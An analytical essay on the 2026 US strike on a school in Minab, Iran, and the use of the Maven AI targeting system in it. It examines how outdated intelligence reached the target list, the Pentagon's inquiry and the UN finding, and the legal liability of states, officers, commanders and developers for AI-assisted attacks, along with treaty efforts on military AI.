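The explosions left many bodies in pieces, which made the first counts unreliable. In early March the province's chief judicial official said that 140 of the dead had been identified and 25 others awaited DNA tests, according to Infobae's *Irán afirma que "la teoría de la paz a través de la* (2026). Iranian state media soon settled on 168 dead, but foreign reports have attributed differing totals to them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) gave at least 175 in March. CNN's Zachary Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, gives 182, made up of 168 children and 14 adults, whereas Gulf News gives 168 as the total.

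| Who counted | Dead |
|---|---|
| Doctors at the local hospital, on the day | At least 108 |
| Chief judicial official, early March | 140 identified, 25 awaiting DNA tests |
| Iranian state media, as reported abroad | 168, at least 175, or 182 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 156, including 120 schoolchildren |
| Airwars | 157 identified by name, including 123 children; at most 168 in total |

Independent checking was difficult. Iran shut down the internet on the first day of the war, kept most foreign journalists out and published no list of names. The number 168 also became a political symbol, and Iran's football team wore it on pins at the World Cup. Airwars, a London group that tracks harm to civilians, spent months identifying the victims from open sources. Its *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* points out that Airwars published names and ages while the Pentagon had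 released nothing. The Airwars count of 157 is the best available minimum because every victim in it has been identified. It also makes it unlikely that 168 is a count of children.

### From military compound to school

The school building once belonged to the neighbouring base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), a branch of Iran's armed forces. AP found that Iran had fenced it off and converted it into a school more than a decade before the strike. Some pupils were the children of Guard officers, and others came from local families. Just Security notes that buildings on the same block still served the IRGC's navy and were lawful targets. A planner could therefore correctly identify the block as military but mistake the school for part of the base.

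NDTV's *An AI 'Kill Chain' Was Behind US Strikes On Iranian School*, which summarises the investigation Bloomberg published in September, describes commercial satellite images that show the conversion. Walls and entrances separating the school from the base appear to have been complete by 2017. A 2018 image shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings.

Officials told Bloomberg that US intelligence analysts noted the changes in 2019, but in a system with no link to the main target database, which continued to list the site as an IRGC facility. An official told AP that an analyst had identified the building as a school about seven years before the strike. If so, that should have kept the building off any target list, whereas a note about new walls would only have called for another look. The inquiry's full report might settle what the analysts recorded.

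In both accounts, the information never reached the people who chose the targets. The Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA) oversees the target database, MIDB, and its delayed replacement, MARS. When Bloomberg asked about the problems, a spokesperson referred in general terms to the thorough work of the agency's analysts, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.

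The school could also have appeared on the no-strike list. Wes Bryant, who worked at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, told AP that officials knew the list was out of date and that cuts to the center had stopped its work on updating the list. The official who spoke to AP said the people developing targets did not know the building was a school, so it seems they had not learned this from any list.

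According to NDTV, *The New York Times* reported in June that targeting officials had relied on seven-year-old satellite imagery that did not show the school. But walls that were complete by 2017 should have appeared in an image from 2019. The image may have been older than reported or too poor to show the changes, or analysts may have seen a base because they expected to see one.

Accounts of what planners believed they were attacking also vary. In March, one person familiar with the strike told The Philadelphia Inquirer that the target list described the building as a factory. Another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. CNN's sources described a suspected IRGC naval base. According to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission found that the United States had relied on intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the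 site. The last two accounts could both be true, since a commander might have been visiting a base. But a report of a commander's location needs a separate check, and correcting an old database entry would not have provided one.

### More than 1,000 targets in a day

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, or about one every 86 seconds. Airwars found, in an analysis cited by AP, that the campaign hit more sites in its opening days than other recent US or Israeli campaigns, including the one in Gaza. Officials told Bloomberg that the Trump administration had ordered an overwhelming assault in late February, and that the collapse of negotiations with Iran shortened the time to prepare it. According to The New Indian Express, staff had to assess and approve more than 1,000 potential targets within days.

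The most serious allegation about those days comes from CNN's sources, who say that important databases contained warnings that intelligence about possible targets in Iran was severely out of date, and that senior commanders bypassed the warnings and approved the strikes. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to supply targets for the start of the war. If this is true, the commanders knew they were taking a risk, even if they did not know that this building was a school.

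Bloomberg's account only partly fits this. The officials it cited said that confidence in the site's military classification stayed high as the target passed through reviews by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, targeting officers, legal advisers and commanders. The warnings may have concerned the databases in general, so reviewers did not connect them with Minab. Senior commanders may also have set the warnings aside before the reviewers saw the target. An investigator with the logs could find out who saw each warning and what they did next.

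The target had plenty of human review, but the reviewers apparently contributed little independent evidence. If they all began with the entry describing an IRGC facility, five approvals were little better than one. A recent commercial satellite image or an online map could have contradicted the entry. The Decoder reports that some targeting experts now propose having software compare each target with public services such as Google Maps and send any mismatch to a person.

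Nobody from a civilian-harm team reviewed the site, according to officials cited by Bloomberg. These teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, so they might have noticed a football pitch beside a supposed military building. But even with the ten people it had before the cuts, Central Command's team would have needed more than 12 working days to review 1,000 targets at an hour each. The team could have concentrated on buildings with old entries if someone had given it the warnings.

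### What the Maven Smart System does

The Maven Smart System, supplied by the software company Palantir, combines satellite imagery, surveillance and other intelligence for planners and commanders. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that US forces used it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons to attack them. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who has written a book on the subject, told GZERO Media (2026) that more than 179 data feeds flow into the system. Adding large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, raised the number of targets it could process from about 1,000 a day to 5,000. Manson warned that the process now moves so fast that people are losing the ability to cross-check it.

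People familiar with the Pentagon's review told Bloomberg that Maven had cut much of the work of preparing target lists from hours to minutes, including judging whether each target suited the aims of the operation. Cooper has said that people keep the final authority over what to attack and when. No public evidence contradicts him, and no report has established that software independently chose the school.

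It is still unclear whether Maven nominated the building or only ranked and displayed a target that planners had already taken from the database. It is also unclear whether a language model played any part in this target, such as summarising the intelligence, whether Maven showed users the age of the entry, and whether the analysts' 2019 remarks were in any of its data feeds. If Maven had the remarks but did not display them, its designers should explain why. If it never received them, whoever kept the two systems separate is responsible for the failure.

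In March, officials thought new technology was unlikely to have caused the mistake, and early evidence pointed to outdated intelligence. Because the strike came days after a public dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense, some people speculated that a version of Claude was partly to blame. Lawfare criticized this speculation, arguing that the problem was the department's conduct, whether or not AI had a part in the targeting. By September, officials involved in the inquiry were telling Bloomberg that some Central Command staff had relied too heavily on AI, expecting Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence.

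The later reports may be consistent with the earlier view, because software can work as its engineers intended while its users rely on it for a check it does not perform. If staff took the absence of a warning to mean that the record was sound, they made an error of omission. Whether they had reason to expect a warning depends on their training and Maven's documentation, neither of which is public.

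Palantir told Bloomberg that it is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that there is no evidence that its software caused the mistake. After the strike, the company added tools to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies that people may have missed. A person familiar with the tools said they had already found some anomalies. The addition suggests that such a check was technically feasible by the time Palantir built it, but does not prove that anyone had asked for one before February.

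Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) argues that AI can amplify intelligence failures it did not create. The public evidence on Minab fits that argument better than the explanation that software mistook a school for a base. The false entry predated the campaign, and planners working with paper folders could have bombed the same building. Maven probably increased the number of old entries that staff could turn into approved targets within a few days. To show that Maven made this strike more likely, investigators would need to know how far down the list the school was, and whether a slower process would have reached it or given someone time to check the entry.

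### The Pentagon's inquiry

CNN's sources say that US staff completed the first two phases of the battle damage assessment within a week of the strike, and that they indicated US responsibility. Reuters reported that an initial internal investigation also found US forces likely responsible. In March the Pentagon announced a further investigation under a general from outside Central Command, whom it has not named. Members of Congress say the general submitted a first version of the report in April.

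Central Command, which had commissioned the investigation, then kept the report for review. Because it had also carried out the strike, the command with the most to lose from the findings could influence when others read them. A US official told CNN that the report was delayed because the failures went back years and involved several layers of possible missteps, which needed further examination.

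By early July nobody had ordered the third phase of the damage assessment, in which analysts, usually from the DIA, examine all the relevant intelligence. CNN's sources called the omission unprecedented for a strike of this importance. The US official replied that the Pentagon intended its investigation to replace the third phase and that the two could not run at the same time. One of the sources disputed this. The third phase could have supplied evidence to those who had to decide who was at fault, though it would not have decided that itself.

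The same source said that Pentagon leaders feared repeating an episode from the year before, when a third-phase DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear facilities. The agency's director later lost his job. This explains why officials might have avoided another independent assessment, but it is one side's account of their motives. Whatever the reason for the secrecy, Central Command let only a handful of officers see what the investigators had learned from interviews. Other commanders, who were still launching strikes, could have used those findings to avoid similar mistakes.

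The Pentagon moved faster after a US missile killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021, accepting responsibility and giving details of the operation in less than a month. In the Minab case, about two dozen Democratic senators were still asking for the report after more than four months. Mike Rounds, a Republican on the Senate's Armed Services and Intelligence committees, also said Congress had not received enough information. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, said the report would come out "when the appropriate time is right", while Trump doubted that a conclusive report was possible. The Pentagon had still published no findings in mid-September, and in December it was unclear whether the inquiry had finished.

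### The UN mission's finding

The Independent International Fact-Finding Mission on Iran, a panel of experts that the UN Human Rights Council created in 2022, reported in September that it had found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had attacked the school and that the attack was indiscriminate and a war crime. The mission described the school as a clearly identifiable civilian object and found no evidence that anyone was using it for military purposes. It reached the same legal conclusion about a strike on a sports centre in Lamerd on the same day. Central Command denies carrying out that attack.

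The mission said that the failure to update the intelligence and confirm the target in Minab was more than negligence. In its view, the United States knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly. CNN's report of bypassed warnings, if accurate, would support this finding. The high confidence that officials described to Bloomberg would count against the finding, at least for the reviewers who had no reason to doubt the entry. According to Shalev, the mission wrote to Washington three times and got no reply, so it had to judge what Americans knew without their cooperation.

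The White House dismissed the Human Rights Council as unserious and said Iran was the only party to have committed war crimes. The State Department said it gave the findings no credibility and noted that the United States had withdrawn from the council. Neither response, as reported, offered a different account of how the school became a target. Global Issues' *UN fact-finding mission on Iran focuses on plight of civilians* (2026) reports that the mission also accused the Iranian government of crimes against humanity against its own people.

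The report is not binding, though prosecutors could use it in a later case. Iranian officials say they have kept weapon fragments from the school as possible evidence for international courts. In late November Iran's president, Masoud Pezeshkian, again held the United States and Israel responsible, according to *'We will never forget'* (2026) by the Iranian state broadcaster PressTV. The public evidence about the missiles and the target list points to the United States.

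### Who could have stopped the strike

The table assumes that the anonymous officials' accounts are broadly accurate. Its last column covers public explanations of the failure at each stage.

| Stage | Who could have stopped the error | What they could have done | Public answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Palantir and the officials who set Maven's requirements | Add a check for outdated or conflicting records | Palantir denies responsibility; no official has explained the requirements |
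| Data | Analysts who saw the changes, and the DIA | Correct the target database and link it to the analysts' remarks | The DIA defended its analysts' work in general terms |
| Validation | Officials who accepted Maven into service | Test whether staff using it would catch a false entry | None |
| Operational use | Intelligence, imagery and legal reviewers | Compare the entry with a recent picture or map | None |
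| Operational use | Senior commanders | Act on the warnings and postpone strikes based on old intelligence | Cooper linked the strike to a US missile but has not explained the reported decision to bypass warnings |
| Operational use | Hegseth and Central Command's leaders | Keep enough civilian-harm staff and have them review the site | No explanation of why nobody reviewed it |
| Post-operation review | Central Command and Hegseth | Too late for Minab, but they could have shared the lessons before further strikes | Hegseth promised the report without giving a date |

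The reviewers in the middle of the process have the best claim to an excuse. An imagery specialist or legal adviser with only minutes to spend, an old picture and no access to the 2019 remarks may have had little chance of discovering the school. Senior commanders have a much weaker excuse if they knew that the intelligence was severely out of date and had the authority to wait. On that evidence, Minab looks more like an accountability gap than a responsibility gap, because at least some people seem to have had the knowledge and control needed to prevent the strike, but no official has publicly explained why the school was on the target list.

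## Who is liable in law for an unlawful AI-assisted attack?

The UN mission's finding that the Minab strike was a war crime does not settle whom a court could convict or who must compensate the families. International law assigns liability in four main ways. A state can be responsible for what its forces did, the person who approved an attack can be guilty of a war crime, a commander can be guilty of failing to prevent or punish one, and a developer or official can be guilty of assisting one. An AI recommendation hinders some of these ways of assigning liability much more than others.

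Suppose a major has the authority to approve the strike on the warehouse in the port town. Her colonel has asked for a hundred approvals a shift. She sees the score of 0.80, spends 40 seconds on the folder without opening the pictures, and approves the strike. The bomb kills two of the fish merchant's workers and three bakers. As before, the engineer's threshold is low and nobody has tested the model at a port.

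### The state

A state is responsible under international law when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its obligations. The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out this test in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Attribution is easy in the warehouse case because the 1907 Hague Convention on land warfare and Additional Protocol I both make a warring state responsible for all acts of members of its armed forces. It does not matter whether the major disobeyed an order or which company wrote the software, and nobody has to prove that she had a guilty mind.

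A breach is harder to prove. Lawyers dispute whether an honest and reasonable mistake about a target violates the rule of distinction, so the families would do better to argue that the major's state failed to take feasible precautions. The pictures were in the folder, and someone could have telephoned the port authority. The state might reply that nothing more was feasible with a hundred nominations a shift. Human Rights Watch rejects that defence, arguing that a force cannot use a lack of time for checking as an excuse when its own choice of an AI-enabled method shortened that time. The argument is strong for a planned attack on a building, because the attack can wait for more checks, but it would be weaker if drones were already taking off.

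The families also lack the log showing the 40 seconds. A court can partly make up for this by expecting the government to justify the attack. In 2022 a district court in The Hague held the Netherlands liable for bombing a walled house in Afghanistan in 2007, because the government had not shown that its forces had enough information to treat the house as a military target. If other courts followed that approach, a state that kept no record of why its software nominated a building would find it harder to defend the attack.

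A state that has broken the law owes full reparation, usually compensation, but few courts can order it to pay. The International Court of Justice hears a dispute only if both states have consented, and the United States withdrew its general consent in the 1980s. State immunity usually prevents courts in one country from hearing claims over another country's military operations. Victims must therefore usually sue in the attacking state's own courts. The Afghan relatives succeeded in such a court, but many governments also have legal protections against these claims at home.

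States more often settle. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran sued the United States at the International Court of Justice. In a 1996 settlement, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million for the families of the Iranian victims without accepting liability, and no court ruled on what the crew and their commanders had done wrong.

### The officer who approved the strike

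The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack at civilians or civilian objects. Under Article 30, a prosecutor must normally prove both intent and knowledge. A person intends a consequence if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. They know of a circumstance if they are aware that it exists. To convict the major, a prosecutor would therefore have to show that she knew the building was civilian, and her defence would be that the program had identified it as a drone workshop.

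Scharf and Bazzy (2026), in *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, say that such a case depends on whether relying on the faulty output was a reasonable mistake of fact. The major may have an easier defence at the ICC. Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes guilt if it negates the required intent or knowledge, and the article does not require the mistake to be reasonable. A careless but sincere belief would be enough. Judges might doubt her sincerity if the pictures obviously showed fish vans, but she never opened them.

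The law is less settled if she suspected the truth. Many legal systems recognise *dolus eventualis*, a state of mind close to recklessness in which someone foresees a possible harm and accepts the risk. In 2003 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held in the Galić case that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians. ICC judges have mostly interpreted Article 30 as excluding *dolus eventualis*, though Scharf and Bazzy rely on scholars who argue that the article allows it.

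The table shows how much depends on what the major believed when she approved the strike.

| What she thought the building was | Has her state broken the law? | Is she guilty under the ICC's usual reading? | Would she be guilty if recklessness were enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A drone workshop, after checking everything available | Probably not | No | No |
| A drone workshop, after 40 seconds without the pictures | Probably, by failing to take precautions | No | Only if she knew she was taking a serious risk |
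| Possibly a civilian building | Yes | Probably not | Yes |
| A fish warehouse | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The software weakens a prosecution most in the second row, because the score gives her a credible reason for her belief. A log can prove that she never opened the pictures, but not what she was thinking. Her training records may be better evidence. If they show that an instructor told her the model was untested at ports, she can't easily claim that she saw no risk. Scharf and Bazzy likewise think that liability may depend on whether her reliance on the system was justified, given its known limitations.

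The UN mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly at Minab, so an ICC prosecutor who relied on that finding would face the dispute over Article 30. The court would also need jurisdiction, and neither the United States nor Iran has joined it. National military law can be easier to apply. In the United States, for example, a service member who negligently fails to perform a duty can be guilty of dereliction. That offence fits the major's conduct rather well, though it carries much less stigma than a war crime.

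Using AI does not always make it harder to establish what an officer knew. In late 2023, as Scharf and Bazzy recount, Israel used an experimental AI audio tool to estimate the location of Ibrahim Biari, a senior Hamas commander. Officers approved a strike despite warnings within the military that it would destroy several apartment buildings. The strike killed Biari and more than 125 civilians. The tool found the right man and the officers had been warned, though Scharf and Bazzy present the case as an example of AI complicating accountability. A prosecutor would have to prove that the officers knew the expected civilian losses were clearly excessive compared with the military advantage of killing Biari. That is hard to prove, but it would be nearly as hard if an informer had supplied the address.

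### The commander

Command responsibility punishes a superior for failing to act. Under Article 28 of the Rome Statute, a prosecutor must prove that:

- forces under the commander's effective control committed a crime, as a result of the commander's failure to control them properly;
- the commander knew about the crime or, in the circumstances, should have known;
- the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent it, stop it or refer it for investigation.

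Civilian superiors such as ministers have more protection. They must have known of the crime or consciously disregarded information that clearly indicated it.

The colonel can be convicted for what he "should have known" only if the major committed a crime. If she sincerely believed there was a drone workshop, she committed no war crime, so there was none for him to prevent or punish. Her mistake would then protect both of them, even though he did much to cause it. The charge would otherwise seem to fit him, because "should have known" is close to negligence, and he set the pace of approvals and could have asked whether anyone had tested the model at a port.

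Suppose that she had seen the crates of fish and approved the strike anyway to meet her quota. The colonel's knowledge then becomes the main issue, and the software may help the prosecution. If his screen displayed average review times of 40 seconds and almost no refusals, he had reason to investigate. Scharf and Bazzy stress that commanders must seek out information reasonably available to them and cannot simply accept their subordinates' assurances. They concede that the standard is harder to meet when the warning signs are inside an opaque model. The duty to refer a crime for investigation also applies after the strike, so a colonel who learned the truth from the log and did nothing could be guilty even if he had suspected nothing beforehand.

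A prosecutor might try to charge the colonel directly by citing the system's error rate. Suppose the colonel knows that one nomination in twenty is wrong and that his reviewers catch none of the errors. If his headquarters attacks 100 sites, the chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or more than 99%. He is then practically certain that his forces will bomb a civilian building, which sounds like awareness that a consequence will occur in the ordinary course of events.

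A commander who knows that some of the targets an AI system recommends will be civilians does not know which ones. The crime consists of directing an attack at civilians, so a court would probably acquit him of it. Otherwise, any general who planned a long campaign from ordinary intelligence would be guilty too, since some of that intelligence is bound to be wrong. The system's error rate would be better evidence against the state, because continuing to attack without fixing a known fault suggests that the state did not take feasible precautions.

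### Developers and officials

Someone who helps another person commit a war crime can also be guilty. Under the Rome Statute, a person who aids or abets a crime, including by providing the means, is guilty only if they act for the purpose of facilitating it. A person who contributes to a crime by a group with a common purpose is guilty only if they do so intentionally and either aim to further the group's criminal activity or know that the group intends to commit the crime.

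The engineer who set the threshold meets neither test. He and the headquarters he was helping both had the lawful aim of finding drone workshops. His low threshold made a mistake more likely, but nobody at the headquarters intended to kill bakers. The same is true of the official who accepted the model into service without a test at a port. Hiding bad test results might be an offence under national law, but it would be complicity only if somebody who used the model committed a crime.

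Complicity becomes plausible when developers know what their customers are doing. In 1946, a British military court tried three men from the firm that supplied Zyklon B gas to Auschwitz. It convicted the owner and his deputy, who had known that the SS was using the gas to kill people, but acquitted the firm's gassing technician, who had no influence over the deliveries. Suppose an engineer kept improving a targeting model after learning that a unit was using it to select civilians to attack. His position could be like the owner's if he had the power to withdraw the model, but might be closer to the technician's if he did not.

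Unlike a gas supplier, who may never hear of a canister again after delivering it, a software supplier who sends monthly updates often sees how people use the product. This could help prosecutors prove what the supplier knew. An engineer embedded with a targeting cell, for example, would find it hard to claim ignorance. Civil claims against the company follow different rules.

### Digital subordinates and digital co-perpetrators

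Scharf and Bazzy want judges to adapt existing law to cases like the colonel's by treating an AI system as a "digital subordinate" of the people who control it. Commanders traditionally have a duty to train their subordinates, intervene before they break the law and discipline them afterwards. For an AI system, training would mean lawful design and rigorous testing, and intervention would mean monitoring the system with the power to override it. Since nobody can discipline a program, discipline would still fall on people.

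The proposal would apply the negligence standard. The colonel could be guilty because he should have known that the model was untested at ports, even if no one proved that the major meant to kill civilians. Scharf and Bazzy would also treat developers, procurement officers and operators as a kind of commander, because they shape which targets the system recommends, often more than an officer in the field does.

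But Article 28 requires a crime, and a program cannot commit one. Scharf and Bazzy themselves say that decision support systems are not sentient and do not make decisions autonomously. To convict the colonel, a court would have to drop the requirement for an underlying crime, which would in effect create a new offence of negligent targeting. The Rome Statute forbids judges to extend the definition of a crime by analogy. This rule may not cover forms of participation such as command responsibility, but the colonel could still fairly object that he had no notice of the offence. A legislature or a treaty could create the offence explicitly.

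Engineers are even harder to treat as commanders. Command responsibility requires effective control, meaning the material ability to prevent or punish a crime, and an engineer who finished work two years before the war cannot call off an airstrike. An official who could still suspend the system would fit the definition.

Their second proposal would make people accessories if they knowingly deploy a system with known or foreseeable risks and it then acts as a "digital co-perpetrator". They base it on the ICC's 2014 conviction of Germain Katanga, a Congolese militia leader who helped to arm the attackers of the village of Bogoro but did not carry out the attack himself. They argue that people who provide a targeting system can likewise make an unlawful attack possible, even though the system itself does not kill anyone.

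The comparison leaves out the judges' finding that Katanga knew the attackers intended to kill the villagers. The headquarters in the port town has no such intention for the engineer to know about. The Katanga judgment is also weaker authority than it may appear, because one of the three judges dissented and both sides withdrew their appeals, so the appeals judges never reviewed it.

Scharf and Bazzy also expect accessory liability to remove the incentive to stay ignorant of how a system works, but it seems more likely to preserve that incentive as long as the test is a knowing contribution, because an official who never asks for the port results faces less risk of liability than one who reads them. A duty to ask would address this better. Their proposals are most useful when someone did know, such as a commander who kept using a system after reading that it was failing.

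### Liability without proof of fault

Other scholars would impose strict liability, which requires no proof of intent, knowledge or negligence. Scharf and Bazzy discuss a proposal by Paul Williams and Ryan Westlake to make participation in a collective system, such as an AI-assisted military infrastructure, enough for criminal responsibility. Their proposal relies on an extended form of joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the Yugoslavia tribunal applied in its 1999 Tadić judgment.

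Scharf and Bazzy reply that even this doctrine has a mental element, because the other participants' crimes must be foreseeable. The Cambodian court that tried Khmer Rouge leaders also refused to apply the extended form, and the Rome Statute does not mention it. A more basic objection is that strict criminal liability would let a court imprison the major in the first row of the table, who had checked everything she could. That would satisfy the demand for a culprit, but give officers little reason to check, since checking would not protect them.

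The objection is weaker if the penalty is money paid by the state. In 2016 the American legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed that states should be strictly liable for "war torts", meaning serious violations of the law of war by autonomous weapons, even if no individual was at fault. In *War Torts* (2022) she widened the proposal to all civilian harm in armed conflict, including harm from lawful attacks. Under the wider version, the bakers' families would need to prove only who dropped the bomb and what they had lost. They would not need the log or have to show that the program counted as a weapon.

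States have accepted a similar rule before. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object is liable for any damage it causes on the ground, whether or not anyone was careless. When a nuclear-powered Soviet satellite broke up over Canada in 1978, the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. But satellites rarely hit anything, and a war can damage thousands of homes in a week, so the states that expect to do most of the bombing would have the most to lose by joining such a scheme for war.

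Critics could also say that war torts would put a price on civilian deaths that a rich state could afford. Because the payment would be the same for a careful mistake and a reckless one, families could not learn from it which had occurred. Crootof intends the scheme to supplement criminal law, so prosecutions could still follow, but a government that had already paid might feel less pressure to investigate. Still, war torts are the only proposal here that would reliably compensate families when everyone involved was careful.

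### What states decided in Geneva

The November 2026 agreement on autonomous weapons followed a week of talks among the 128 parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Cyprus Mail's *Countries agree to UN talks aiming to regulate ‘killer robots’ by 2028* (2026) reports that about 100 countries wanted legally binding rules soon, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The convention works by consensus, so any one party can block a decision. Khaama Press reports that Brazil, Austria and five other countries proposed formal negotiations on a binding treaty, but that the proposal failed.

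Some delegations objected even to the word "negotiate", according to a Swiss broadcaster's report relayed in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*. The parties settled on "develop". A group of government experts now has two years to produce an instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol, according to Anews. This goes further than the group's previous mandate, which was only to consider and formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", as quoted in a United Nations document (2025). But the recommendation will not bind anyone by itself, and the states that opposed a treaty in 2026 can do so again in 2028.

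The experts had agreed on those elements in September. According to Politis' *Όπλα AI χωρίς «φρένο»*, a Greek-language summary of a *Washington Post* report, the United States and Russia pressed for changes that weakened the text. Human Rights Watch, which followed the talks, said the final version dropped references to how states design and develop the weapons, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. The text still recognises that complying with the law of war requires human control and judgement.

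The deleted duty of traceability would have required states to keep the kind of records that could show what the major saw, and the deleted reference to design would have covered the engineer's threshold. Without them, the instrument could require states to keep weapons under human control but leave investigators with little evidence of whether states had done so.

The United States preferred non-binding guidelines and proposed writing them over five years, according to IBTimes UK's *US Plans To Resist Binding Killer Robot Rules*. In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, it had argued that autonomous functions could reduce civilian casualties by making attacks more accurate. Russia has long maintained that existing humanitarian law is sufficient. In November it delayed the opening session by insisting that observers speak only at the end, a demand no other state supported.

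Opponents of a treaty are right that existing law already prohibits the attack on the warehouse, and a treaty that only repeated the prohibition would add little. Their argument is weaker on enforcement, because it is unclear under existing law whether a commander who negligently relies on a bad system is liable, and the law does not specify what records the commander must keep.

Support for a treaty is nevertheless broad. On 29 October the General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution urging negotiations on autonomous weapons. Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* names the five opponents as the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus. China, one of nine countries that abstained, says it will favour a binding instrument once conditions are ripe. Some observers and former military officers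 told Cyprus Mail that states should consider a process outside the convention, so that no single country could block the rest. The resulting treaty would bind only the states that joined it, and the main opponents probably would not join.

### Why decision support may fall outside

A treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover the warehouse program. The program selects a target, but the major approves the attack and an aircrew carries it out. An autonomous weapon needs no human intervention at either step, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Scharf and Bazzy complain that UN expert groups have focused on fully autonomous weapons while armed forces were already using AI decision support.

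Campaigners could argue that 40 seconds without the pictures is not real intervention, so the program and the bomber together amount to an autonomous weapon. Her government would reply that she could have refused. The government would probably win unless the treaty defined what a person must do for their approval to count. Without such a definition, a state could escape the treaty's strictest rules by adding an approval button to a system that would otherwise count as autonomous. The experts could prevent this by defining intervention in terms of time, information and authority to refuse, but several states want to keep the definition narrow.

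### The General Assembly's work on military AI

The General Assembly has started a separate discussion that does include decision support. In December 2025 it adopted a resolution on AI in the military domain proposed by the Netherlands and South Korea. The United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* (2025) records a vote of 167 to 5, with the United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Burundi against. The United States had supported a similar resolution a year earlier.

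The resolution led to three days of meetings in Geneva in June 2026, the first on this subject under UN auspices, according to Klare (2026) in *UN Members Discuss AI in the Military Domain*. The UN disarmament office, UNODA, describes them as "informal exchanges" whose formal outcome was to be a factual summary for the First Committee. Decision support is therefore now on the UN's agenda, but nobody has a mandate to write rules for it.

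The disagreement continued in the First Committee in October. PressAfrik's *Guerre numérique et IA militaire* reports that the European Union and the Non-Aligned Movement insisted on keeping humans in control, and that Pakistan pointed out that armed forces already use AI to identify targets. The United States said that the UN was not the right place to discuss "superintelligence in the military domain". Supporters of international rules looked ahead to the next REAIM summit on responsible military AI, planned for Nairobi in April 2027.

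In December 2025 the General Assembly voted by 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, to demand that humans keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI until nuclear weapons are eliminated. The United States, Russia, the United Kingdom and France were among those opposed. Resolutions of this kind do not bind states, so this one is better evidence of what most governments want than of their legal obligations.

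### A moratorium on AI-based targeting

In its briefing for the June meetings, Human Rights Watch joined Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 300 groups, in calling for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The moratorium is aimed at AI that supports human decisions, and Human Rights Watch has called separately for a treaty on autonomous weapons.

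The moratorium would last until states had met four main conditions. Systems would have to avoid unreliable data and data gathered in violation of human rights. People would need meaningful control, which means that recommendations must not be too many or too fast for users to cope with mentally. Life-and-death decisions would have to be deliberate and not automated in practice. Systems would also have to be predictable, reliable, explainable and traceable. Human Rights Watch also asks states to be transparent immediately about how they use AI and to give victims accessible ways to seek redress.

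The conditions address much of what went wrong in the warehouse case. A limit on volume would rule out the colonel's hundred approvals a shift, and traceability would give the families' lawyers records to request. But the scope of the conditions depends largely on what "the basis for" a decision means. If software flags the lorries and an analyst then confirms the building's contents from the port authority's records, the AI has prompted the inquiry but is arguably not the basis of the decision. A stricter reading would cover any target that software had helped to find. It might also cover programs that identify incoming missiles, which few armed forces would give up.

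It would also be difficult to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they can't tell from a target list whether a person or a program compiled it. A government that suspected its enemy of cheating would have a strong incentive to cheat too. Such a rule would also conflict with the US goal of military AI dominance, and the American argument that more precise systems save civilians would apply to decision support as much as to autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch could answer that states should have to demonstrate this benefit before relying on it, which is reasonable because nobody has published good error rates.

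A narrower agreement might attract more states. It could require armed forces to log every AI-generated nomination and give the log to investigators. It could also require states to make it an offence for a commander to use a targeting system in conditions in which he knows, or should know, it has not been tested. The colonel would then have had a clear duty before the strike, and a prosecutor would not need to prove that the major meant to kill anyone.

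## What does the company that supplies the system answer for?

A software company whose product contributes to an unlawful strike will rarely face a criminal charge. Its duties come mainly from its contract with the government that bought the software, and the bakers' families are not a party to that contract.

Armed forces often assemble a decision support system from several suppliers' products. For the warehouse program, one company might supply the data platform, which combines the feeds and displays the results. A second might supply the image model that detects the lorries, and a third the language model that drafts the summary in the target folder. The coalition provides the satellite pictures and the target database. Its staff choose the settings, such as which feeds to include and whether to keep the engineers' threshold.

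The system could nominate the fish merchant even if every part worked as its supplier promised. The image model correctly detects lorries, the platform displays the entry "disused" as it should, and the language model accurately summarises both. Only someone who tests the whole system can find this kind of fault. The contract should name that tester, who might work for the government or for the prime contractor (the company that holds the main contract).

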